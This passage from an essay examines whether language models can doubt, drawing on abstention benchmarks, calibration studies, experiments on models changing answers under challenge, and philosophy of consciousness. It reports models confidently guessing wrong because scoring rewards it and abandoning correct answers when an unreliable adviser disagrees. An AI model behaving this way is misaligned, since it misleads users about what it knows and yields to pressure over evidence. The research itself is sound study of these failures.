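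The paper also explains where models' wrong answers come from. A model learning to imitate text can't work out arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from patterns. If 20 percent of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, the theory predicts that it will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors. It should rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because they appear often. Later training could teach the model to abstain when it doesn't know a birthday, but ordinary grading gives developers little reason to do this.

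The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that guessing raises scores, not how much of a model's guessing the scoring has caused. Results from *AbstentionBench* fit the explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one family of models at successive stages of training. Learning from sample answers and human preferences mostly improved abstention, but a later stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers made it worse.

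Two of OpenAI's reasoning models illustrate the problem with accuracy scores. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives their results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate, and would rank higher on accuracy alone, though it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

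### Choosing when to answer

Kalai and colleagues later ran a version of this comparison that resembles Hampton's experiment with monkeys, which compared tests the animals chose with tests they had to take. Under ordinary conditions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent of the questions right and 20.8 percent wrong, and did not answer the rest. When it was told that only right answers would earn credit and that it should guess if unsure, it answered almost everything and got 21.8 percent right.

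When the model could choose whether to answer, about 43 percent of its answers were right. When told to guess, it answered an additional 61.7 percent of the questions, but its share of right answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points. About 9 percent of the extra answers were therefore right, assuming the model did about as well as before on the questions it had already chosen to answer. This means it abstained more often when it was more likely to be wrong. The comparison does not show how it chose. It may have used a signal of its own ignorance, or it may have noticed that some questions were obscure, as an outsider could.

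In February 2026, the team tested four larger reasoning models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried a simple check. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system replied "I don't know" if they did not. The percentages below follow from the average scores in the paper, give or take a point:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
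|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers and only a seventh of its right ones. The variation between the model's answers helped identify its mistakes, but the model mostly didn't act on that information when it answered only once. As with semantic entropy, the uncertainty the check reveals may belong to the whole system rather than to the model in a single run.

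The researchers then told the models how much credit they would get for abstaining, equivalent to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points for an error. With one exception, the models abstained more as the penalty rose. But without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so never answering would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75 percent of a model's answers were right, although it should have answered only when it was at least 75 percent sure. The models may have overestimated their chances, or may have judged them correctly and answered anyway.

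The models in *AbstentionBench*, such as GPT-4o and o1, are much older than Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The 2026 results support the benchmark's broad finding that capable models often answer when they should abstain. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro almost none, which is evidence against a general rule that reasoning training eliminates abstention. The questions were about obscure facts, so the results don't show whether newer reasoning models would ask for the dog's weight. Developers have released newer models since February 2026.

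### Whether hedges match confidence

A model can also give an answer and hedge it. Its hedges are well calibrated if they match how often its answers are right, and faithful if they match the model's own confidence. Hedges can have one of these properties without the other. For example, a model that is sure of a popular myth and states it without hedging is faithful but overconfident.

Models were poorly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions that also measures how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. According to Kalai and colleagues, most models had a calibration error above 70 percent, at a time when all of them got fewer than 30 percent of the questions right. A model that was right 15 percent of the time and usually claimed to be 90 percent sure would have an error of about that size. Even a perfectly calibrated model can answer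 when it would be better not to, for example if it always answers wrongly and gives its confidence as 0 percent.

How accurately models state their confidence depends on how difficult the questions are and how researchers ask for it. Kirichenko and colleagues cite several studies in which the uncertainty models stated was of limited use and generalized poorly. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues cite others in which models stated their confidence accurately when researchers asked in a suitable way (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, 2025).

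Faithfulness is harder to measure because it requires an independent measure of the model's confidence. Kumaran and colleagues used token probabilities, but their main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, produced probabilities that were too extreme. To calibrate them, the researchers had to divide the model's scores by 3.3 before converting them to probabilities. For a choice between two answers, this turns a probability of 0.99 into about 0.80. If the model said it was 80 percent sure, its report would match the adjusted probability but be far below the original.

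The way a model reports its uncertainty also matters. Mazzaccara and colleagues found that, in a small Qwen model, internal features that controlled whether the model wrote "might" had almost no effect on its numerical confidence ratings. At least one of these two forms of expression must therefore have been a poor guide to whatever the features represented.

Training can help a model's stated uncertainty match how likely it is to be correct. Sabrina Mielke and colleagues trained a conversational model to hedge according to an estimate of whether its answer was correct, as Cochinescu (2026) describes in *Truth for Believable AI*. Kirichenko and colleagues cite evidence from Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues that further training can improve how models express uncertainty in words. But such training might change only what a model writes, not how heavily it relies on the answer.

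### Holding on and giving way

People often find that a language model defends a wrong answer, and also that it abandons a right one as soon as they object. Kumaran and colleagues designed an experiment to explain how both can happen:

1. Gemma chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the researchers recorded its confidence.
2. They gave it a second prompt that either showed its first answer or replaced it with "xx".
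3. The prompt also said that another model had answered the question, and gave that model's accuracy as anything from 50 to 100 percent. The other model's answer agreed with Gemma's, disagreed with it, or was hidden. (There was no other model, and the researchers chose the advice.)
4. Gemma gave a final answer.

Gemma changed its answer in 13.1 percent of cases when its earlier answer was shown, and in 32.5 percent when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2 and 85.0 percent. Showing the earlier answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 0.21, although it provided no new information about the city.

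To test whether Gemma was only copying the answer in front of it, the researchers asked it to pick the even number from a pair, a trivial task, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed these planted answers 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for its own answers. It was therefore still using the question and changing its answer in response to real mistakes, at least on a task this easy.

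Kumaran and colleagues also compared Gemma with an ideal reasoner who follows the rules of probability. If an adviser who is right with probability *a* disagrees with her, and there are only two options, her odds should change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (1 − *a*) / *a*

Suppose a person is 80 percent confident in her answer, which is odds of four to one, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. Her new odds are 4 × 0.3 / 0.7, or about 1.7 to one, so her confidence should fall to 63 percent and she should keep her answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, disagreement changed its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the ideal amount. A change that large would take the person from 80 percent to about 37 percent, and she would switch. Agreement changed Gemma's confidence by close to the ideal amount, at 1.095 times.

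An adviser who is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so their advice should have no effect. Yet when such an adviser disagreed and Gemma could not see its own first answer, Gemma switched answers more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. The threshold rose to 0.92 when the adviser was right 60 percent of the time and to 0.96 at 70 percent.

This behavior fits the credence account in one respect, since Gemma was less likely to change answers it was more confident in. It also resembles what Peirce describes, because a challenge unsettles an answer that had been stable. Gemma gave more weight to more accurate advisers, as someone with a real doubt about the answer should. But it also seems to have reacted to disagreement itself, and disagreement from an adviser no better than chance is no reason for doubt. A user who sees a model change its answer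 when challenged therefore can't tell whether it has found a mistake.

GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see. The researchers found the excessive response to disagreement in other models too, but could not test o1-preview for it because they had no access to its probabilities. These models are now old. The later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, by Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and colleagues, reports both biases across diverse models, in reasoning tasks as well as simple factual questions.

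### Whether "wait" is a sign of doubt

Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with a word like "Wait", and may then go back over a calculation and correct it, much as a person does when a result looks wrong. But a model may also have learned that good solutions contain such phrases, and if it wrote "Wait" at regular intervals, it would look thoughtful whether or not it had made a mistake.

Suppose a model takes 100 correct steps and 100 incorrect ones. If it writes "Wait" after 30 of each, the word doesn't help locate the mistakes. If it writes "Wait" after 60 of the incorrect steps and 10 of the correct ones, the word tracks likely error. For the model to be acting on its uncertainty, the word would still have to affect what comes next, for example by leading the model to fix the incorrect steps and leave the correct ones alone.

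*AbstentionBench* contains some indirect evidence that models express uncertainty out of habit. Training explicitly encouraged s1, one of the reasoning models it tests, to write "Wait" and criticize itself at length. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted uncertainty in the chains of reasoning as well as in the final answers, precision fell, especially for models like s1, meaning that a larger share of the uncertainty they counted was about questions that did have answers. Some of that uncertainty may have been reasonable at the time, since a person can doubt a sum halfway through and then settle it. But the result suggests that s1's expressions of uncertainty are a poor guide to which questions are unanswerable.

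Checking can also fail to catch a mistake. Sathish describes o1 trying to count the letter "r" in "strawberry", writing pages of redundant checks on the positions of the letters, and still getting the count wrong. This is only one anecdote about an early reasoning model, but it shows that the amount of checking is a bad measure of doubt, or at least of useful doubt.

There is better evidence that models can find errors when someone else arranges the check. Gemma usually rejected the wrong answers that Kumaran and colleagues planted, and the consistency check in the 2026 experiment removed far more wrong answers than right ones. But in both cases the researchers decided when to check. A model that checked every answer in the same way would be like the pilot who goes through a checklist before every flight. Its checks could be useful even if doubt didn't prompt them.

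Researchers could test whether a model's own checks are different by planting an error in its reasoning and seeing whether it stops there more often than at the same point in an unaltered version. They could also insert "Wait" after a correct step. If the model reexamines the step and keeps it, the word has prompted a check that responds to the evidence. If the model invents a mistake, the word is working more like the objections of Gemma's unreliable adviser.

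### Training a model to begin with doubt

Sathish's *Pramana* makes doubt a compulsory first step. The method, based on the Nyāya tradition, has six stages:

1. Identify what kind of doubt the problem raises.
2. List the sources of evidence.
3. Construct an argument that includes a general rule and an example.
4. Test the conclusion by supposing that it is false.
5. Look for fallacies.
6. Decide whether the result is established or still only a hypothesis.

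Sathish's larger model had 8 billion weights and learned the method from 55 worked examples. The smaller model had 3 billion weights and learned from 20 examples, but it followed the format just as often.

The larger model's perfect score on ten test problems does not show much. A model with a 75 percent chance of solving each problem would solve all ten about 6 percent of the time. The larger model also started from a version of DeepSeek-R1, which could already reason step by step, so its success may not have come from the new method. More importantly, right answers to logic puzzles do not show that the doubt step contributed to them.

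A better test of the method would include problems with missing information, where the model should remain in doubt. If the model had learned only the format, it would probably name a doubt in the first stage and give a definite answer in the last, like the reasoning models in *AbstentionBench*. If the first stage guided the rest, the model should look for evidence relevant to the doubt it named, and stop at a hypothesis when there is none.

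### Doubt as an engineered stance

Cochinescu leaves the language model unchanged and adds a separate program that controls how its answers are expressed. He calls the result a "truth stance", meaning a disposition to show uncertainty, admit mistakes and revise stated beliefs. He defines it by behavior and does not claim that the system can observe its own inner states.

The program estimates confidence from the model's token probabilities and from how many of eight further answers agree with the first, and normally uses the lower estimate. It records where each claim came from. It can assert a claim from the model's own memory without hedging if confidence is high, but it always hedges a claim that a user has just supplied. If confidence is low, it may decline to answer. It stores claims between conversations, and when a user corrects a high-confidence claim, it accepts the correction only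 if a separate collection of documents supports it.

Cochinescu tested the program with a very small Qwen model on the capitals and continents of 60 countries, in 120 simulated conversations. The program's rate of confident falsehoods was 1.8 percent, compared with 8.7 percent for a version that asserted everything, but it answered fewer questions (83.3 percent instead of 92.5 percent). When a user contradicted something it had stored, the program accepted 12 of 27 true corrections and 19 of 131 false ones. This is better than accepting every correction, but much of the pattern follows from the design, since the documents were mostly accurate and rarely supported a false correction.

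The program failed several of the tests that Cochinescu had set in advance. He had expected its expressed confidence to match its accuracy more closely than that of the version that asserted everything. But that version was almost perfectly calibrated, because about 90 percent of its answers were right and the scoring treated each assertion as a claim to be 90 percent sure. Its calibration was uninformative, like that of the forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning. The program also missed its targets for reducing contradictions and for showing that recording the source of a claim helped.

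He then measured how well the program's wording separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, for which 0.5 is chance, was 0.66 when the program relied on agreement between repeated answers and 0.41 when it relied on token probabilities. In one case, the model gave an out-of-date capital with an average token probability of 0.94. The test used only 60 facts, and the range of uncertainty around 0.66 includes chance, so a larger trial might not confirm even the better result. A simpler rule that ignored the source of a claim did at least as well.

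Whether the whole system doubts anything depends on the account of doubt. Its confidence estimate affects what it asserts, when it declines and which corrections it accepts, which is part of the role Lee and Peirce give to doubt. But it looks for evidence in a fixed order and accepts any correction to a weakly held belief, even when its documents contradict the user. Cochinescu did not test the system on people, so it is not known whether they would or should trust it more.

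The program guarantees only that each "I was wrong" it outputs is backed by a recorded revision. The guarantee does not cover the rest of the sentence, which repeats what the program supposedly said before. In 10 of its 31 admissions, the program retracted a claim that it had stored but had never made in that conversation.

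## Whether doubt requires feeling, stakes or consciousness

Cochinescu's program declines to answer when its confidence is low, but presumably it feels no unease, has nothing to lose by being wrong, and is not conscious. Some people think any one of these gaps shows that a machine cannot doubt, whatever it computes. Each claim needs its own argument, since someone could hold, for example, that doubt has to be felt but does not depend on having anything to lose.

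### Whether doubt has to be felt

A woman on her way to work who doubts that she turned off her stove may have a nagging feeling that comes back until she checks. Peirce compared doubt to an irritation, and Hookway thinks that such a feeling directs attention to one possible mistake among many. According to this argument, without the feeling she would only assign a lower probability to the stove being off and tend to turn back, and a machine could do both without doubting anything.

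Psychologists have studied a related feeling: people who can't recall a word often feel that they know it. Experimenters can check whether they then recognize it in a list. Asher Koriat argued that this feeling depends on how much comes to mind and how easily, whether or not it is correct. Someone trying to recall the capital of Australia may think at once of Sydney, with its harbor and opera house, and feel that she knows the answer. The feeling is therefore an imperfect sign of what a person knows, and a feeling of uncertainty presumably is too.

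This does not show that the feeling is only a signal of doubt. Ignorance and doubt are different, so the feeling could signal a person's ignorance and also be her doubt. Cases where doubt and the feeling occur separately would be better evidence.

Moon's theist, who began to doubt after considering an argument from evil, seems to still have her doubt that evening, when she is cooking dinner and feels no doubt. Moon compares this with belief, since people still believe that 2 + 2 = 4 while they are asleep. The theist's doubt that evening seems to be more than a disposition to doubt. A theist who has never heard the argument may also be disposed to doubt, in the sense that she would start doubting if someone questioned her, but Moon says that she may have no doubt yet. The first theist changed when she heard the argument, and the change lasted after the feeling faded.

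A more cautious claim is that a doubter must be ready to have the feeling whenever the question comes up. That fits the theist, but people have many doubts that they can think about calmly. A man who reads a forecast of dry weather may look at the sky, doubt the forecast and pick up an umbrella without feeling uneasy.

The feeling of doubt can also occur without doubt. Suppose a woman has drunk too much coffee and feels that something is wrong with a sum she has checked twice. Once she realizes the coffee caused the feeling, she may say she doesn't doubt the sum and is only jittery. Whether the feeling amounts to doubt seems to depend on whether it makes her rely on the sum less, so its effect matters more than how it feels.

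Doubt does not seem to require unpleasant feelings either. David Chalmers has imagined conscious beings, called Vulcans, who have no pleasant or unpleasant experiences. If a Vulcan pilot's two fuel gauges disagreed and she refused to take off until she had measured the fuel, it would be natural to say she doubted the gauges. She might still have a neutral feeling of uncertainty, so the example counts only against the view that doubt has to be uncomfortable.

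For anyone who thinks doubt must feel uncomfortable, *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) suggests a way to study machines without first deciding whether they are conscious. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colors apart, so we can conclude that they don't experience color even if we don't know whether they experience anything. Similarly, researchers could ask whether a machine has any state that would be pleasant or unpleasant if the machine were conscious. If it has none, it has no uncomfortable doubts, whether or not it is conscious.

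Finding such a state would not show that the machine felt it. Winkielman and Berridge argue that emotions can be unconscious, while Mark Solms asks how anyone could have a feeling without feeling it. McClelland's question does not depend on that dispute, because it concerns only what the state would be like if it were conscious.

### Whether being wrong has to matter

Mistakes can harm or kill living things. Rosa imagines a creature outside a cave that may contain a predator. If the creature can only believe that the predator is there or that it isn't, it will act on its belief without testing it, and may be eaten. A creature that can be uncertain is more likely to survive. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that people's errors affect their relationships, livelihoods and identities, whereas a language model's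 errors "carry no internal repercussions".

These points suggest an argument that machines cannot doubt:

1. To doubt a claim is to treat being wrong about it as something to avoid.
2. Being wrong is something for a creature to avoid only if it can make things worse for that creature.
3. Nothing can be better or worse for a machine. Its mistakes cost only the people who use it.
4. Therefore, a machine cannot doubt.

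The second step is too strong, because people doubt things that make no difference to them. A woman of 95 may doubt that anyone will live on Mars by 2150, although she will not be alive to find out and nothing she does depends on it. An accountant who has already been paid and is about to retire can also doubt a client's figures, even if only the client would lose money if they were wrong.

A defender can answer that some things still matter to the old woman and the accountant. Perhaps a doubter only needs to care about something, even if a particular doubt is about something trivial. This version fits the examples, but the defender must now explain why doubts about Mars should depend on caring about something else. One possible reason is that nothing can count as a mistake for a system that has no needs. But then machines also couldn't have beliefs or make errors in arithmetic. That argument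 is closer to skepticism about whether a model's words mean anything than to an objection about doubt.

Rosa's cave shows why the ability to be uncertain is useful, and it also shows that what is at stake can vary while the uncertainty stays the same. Suppose the creature gives a probability of 0.1 to there being a predator, and that shelter is worth 5 points to it. If meeting the predator would cost it 20 points, entering is worth:

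0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5

If meeting the predator would cost 100 points, entering is worth:

0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5

The creature should enter in the first case and stay outside in the second, but its doubt that the cave is empty is 0.1 in both. Rosa himself gives stakes a larger role, since he thinks an intelligent system may also remain uncertain because too much depends on making up its mind. On the credence account, high stakes would be a reason to delay acting rather than to doubt more.

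Language models' stated confidence doesn't seem to depend on the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models on three sets of questions while raising the penalty for wrong answers. Their average stated confidence hardly changed, and it predicted which answers were right about as well as before. But the models failed to abstain when they should have, and would have scored better if they had used their stated confidence to decide when to abstain.

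Someone who thinks doubt requires stakes might say this is what we should expect from a system that doesn't care about penalties. However, people can also be unresponsive to them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) predicted that people would suspend judgment more often if they could earn money for being accurate. In the group without AI advice, the rate of suspended judgment was 17 percent when no money was at stake. Offering money did not significantly raise that rate, but it did make the group more confident.

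Some participants in the experiment suspended judgment when they had no money to gain or lose. A model's failure to respond to a penalty is therefore poor evidence that it has no doubt, though it is good evidence that it doesn't use its doubt well. The experiment does not show that stakes never matter, because earning money is a much weaker incentive than avoiding a predator.

### Whether a doubter has to be conscious

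Rosa sets consciousness aside because otherwise philosophers would have to settle whether machines can be conscious before asking whether they can be uncertain. This choice of method does not show that something without consciousness can doubt. He also allows philosophers to use a technical notion of an attitude that may differ from the ordinary one. A machine could then be uncertain in the technical sense even if people still disagreed about whether it doubted in the ordinary sense.

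If Moon is right about the theist, doubts do not have to be conscious states, but it may still be true that only a conscious subject can have them. The theist can bring her doubt back to mind, and some philosophers think that an unconscious state counts as mental only if its owner could become conscious of it. Moon's examples cannot show that a subject that is never conscious could doubt, because the people in them are all conscious at least some of the time.

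One reason to accept such a rule is that it separates the theist's unconscious doubt from other unconscious processes, such as digestion. But a functionalist can separate them too, because the theist's doubt affects what she says about God, what she concludes from other claims and whether she looks for a reply to the argument, while her digestion has no such role. The rule therefore needs further support, without which the claim that a doubter must be conscious mostly restates the conclusion.

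Theories of consciousness explain what makes a state conscious, but not whether doubt has to be conscious. According to higher-order theories, associated with David Rosenthal, a state is conscious if its owner has a suitable thought about being in it. A rat may have a confidence signal that affects how long it waits for a reward, but these theories imply that its uncertainty is unconscious unless it also represents itself as unsure.

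Metacognitive monitoring may not be enough to make uncertainty conscious either. In Fleming and Daw's model, a second computation estimates whether a choice was correct. That estimate is about the choice, whereas a higher-order theorist would look for a representation of the uncertainty itself. If a machine represented its own uncertainty in the right way, the theorist would have to conclude that the uncertainty was conscious or explain what else was missing.

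Global workspace theory, by contrast, holds that the brain's many specialized processes work mostly separately, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. On this theory, a doubt about the stove would be conscious if the woman could talk about it, reason from it and change her plans because of it.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, defend a version of this theory and think it does not rule out conscious machines. They argue that a conscious machine must have a workspace that lets it make information available for flexible use and monitor itself, which includes detecting its errors and modeling what it does and doesn't know. The small Qwen model does not seem to make its uncertainty available for flexible use, because its uncertainty features controlled the word "might"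 but not its confidence ratings.

Both theories allow unconscious uncertainty, so someone who accepts either can say that a machine has doubts but is not conscious of them.

### A workspace in a language model

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that something like a global workspace had developed in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal representations that the model was ready to put into words, whether or not it did. They measured how a small change in the activations at one layer would, on average, affect the activations at the last layer, from which the model computes its next token:

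*J* = average of (change in last-layer activations / change in activations at this layer)

*J* is a large table of numbers, since each layer has many activations. The average covers a thousand pieces of text and includes effects on later tokens as well as the next one. Using many texts matters because an activation might lead to "Spanish" in one sentence by accident. If it tends to make the model more likely to produce "Spanish" across many texts, it probably represents something the model could report.

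Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these representations the J-space. According to Dehaene and Naccache, it accounts for less than 10 percent of the variation in activations at any layer. Gurnee's team selected these representations only because the model could report them, but found that the model also used them for other purposes. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7.

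They also gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" in the J-space with "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", but it still continued the passage in Spanish. The model therefore used the J-space to answer questions about the language, while a more automatic process used the language to continue the text. Suppressing the J-space left the model fluent but made complex reasoning harder.

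This is evidence for what philosophers call access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains it for general readers as activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on how this relates to subjective experience. They also don't claim that the model has the full structure that global workspace theory attributes to the brain. In the brain, for example, signals travel back and forth to keep information in the workspace, while a language model passes information through its layers in one direction for each token. The method, in its basic form, identifies only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

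Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache to comment, and the researchers revised their report partly in response to the pair's questions. Dehaene and Naccache think the model meets their requirement of global availability but shows only early signs of self-monitoring. For instance, after the training that turned it into an assistant, "damn" appeared in its J-space when it failed to suppress a thought. Before that training, the model seemed to have a workspace without self-monitoring. Dehaene and Naccache also urge caution because the model has no body or lasting memory of events, and its sense of self differs from a person's.

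They also observed that when the model receives ambiguous evidence, its early layers represent the ambiguity, but the J-space soon settles on one possibility. Workspace theorists see this as a similarity to the brain, where information tends to enter consciousness all at once or not at all. But it is a problem for anyone looking for doubt in the workspace. If only one answer gets there, the uncertainty may be lost before the model can reason about it, as when Rosa's larger system treats a probability of 0.85 as certainty.

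The model could still represent its uncertainty separately. A person looking at the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit sees only one animal at a time, but can know that the drawing is ambiguous. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model fabricated search results, words such as "fake" and "fraud" appeared in its J-space, though it did not always write them. That looks like doubt about a source. If removing these representations made the model rely more on the fabricated results, they would serve part of the function that Peirce and Lee give to doubt.

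The same method could test doubt about the model's own answers. Researchers would alter the model's internal state directly, as in Lindsey's concept-injection study, but would replace a representation of being unsure with one of being sure. If the model then stopped hedging, checking and planning for a mistake, its uncertainty would have been globally available. A workspace theorist would take this as evidence of conscious doubt, but a philosopher who thinks consciousness requires a living body would not be persuaded.

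### Denials that a machine could disprove

Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that language models have any of this self-monitoring. Metacognition is one of seven "fault lines" they describe between human and artificial judgment. People can notice their uncertainty and withhold judgment, but they claim that language models have no internal monitors for uncertainty or likely error and can't suspend judgment. Only some of these denials suggest tests that a machine could pass.

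The claim that models cannot track how reliable they are is testable. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* reports that a model's internal activations predicted whether it needed a tool to complete a task, with AUC values between 0.89 and 0.96, much better than what the model itself wrote about needing one. This shows that the model had the information, but not that it used it. Ackerman's games provide better evidence that models use such information, although the effects were small. These results are evidence that models monitor themselves to some extent, but they do not show that models do it well.

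Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that when a model writes "I'm not sure", the words do not express an internal confidence signal. Researchers can test this by changing the supposed signal and seeing whether the words change. Mazzaccara and colleagues did this with the Qwen model. Their results show that a hedge can depend on more than a habit of wording, though they don't show that the model was monitoring itself.

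The claim that language models cannot suspend judgment is harder to assess, because it treats judging and producing text as the same thing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write, "Humans can refrain from judging; LLMs must predict." A model does have to compute a probability for each next token, but the tokens can spell "I don't know", just as a person can suspend judgment and say so. If declining to answer counts as suspending judgment, Claude Opus 4.5 did so on many of the questions that Kalai and colleagues asked. Requiring no output at all would have little to do with judgment, and would also rule out people who say "I don't know".

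A better test is whether a model holds back when it has reason to. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) measured whether AI agents would issue a forecast about something unknowable. Fabricated evidence led them to issue one, but a single instruction brought their actions back into line with their judgment. The paper notes that attempts to correct people's biases rarely work so well. A person with a doubt can often hold back unprompted, so the agents' need for an instruction is a weakness in how they used their ability to hold back, but it doesn't prove that they lacked that ability.

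The claim that errors have no repercussions for a model comes with no clear test. If it means that mistakes don't affect what the model does next, it is false in some cases, because Gemma usually rejected the wrong answers researchers planted. If it means that nothing is good or bad for the model, McClelland's search for pleasant and unpleasant states would be relevant, but the model's correct answers and sensible hedges would not.

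Quattrociocchi and colleagues' broadest claim is about "Epistemia", their name for a condition in which plausible text replaces evaluating whether something is true. They say it persists even when a model's outputs are accurate and calibrated, so no improvement in a model's answers could count against them. They also say that models lack internal machinery for verifying claims and maintaining beliefs, so experiments on a model's internal states could still prove them wrong. But they accept that young children monitor their uncertainty, and the evidence for that comes largely from what children say and do. They would need to explain why similar behavior is such weak evidence in a machine.

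One reply is that people and machines differ only in degree. Both act on uncertain evidence when their confidence is high enough and hold back when it isn't. People learn this threshold partly from the consequences of their actions, and models learn it from patterns in data. This reply counters the claim that machines can't hold back, but it counts too much as doubt. Even the school's camera system would fit the description if it paused whenever an identification had a low probability.

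Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, object that Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a language model on its own with a person who has colleagues, records and institutions to correct her. People often fail to suspend judgment when they should, and science is reliable partly because people check each other's work. Cabitza and Colombo agree that a model has no understanding or responsibility of its own, and they do not conclude that models doubt. They want to evaluate the whole practice in which people question, check and use what a model writes.

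The experiment on AI advice supports looking at the whole practice. In its first studies, people without access to an AI tool suspended judgment 36 percent of the time. People who could consult one hardly ever said they didn't know, although they were conscious and just as capable of unease. This supports the warning about plausible text replacing judgment. It also means that feelings, interests and consciousness do not ensure that someone will doubt when there is reason to.
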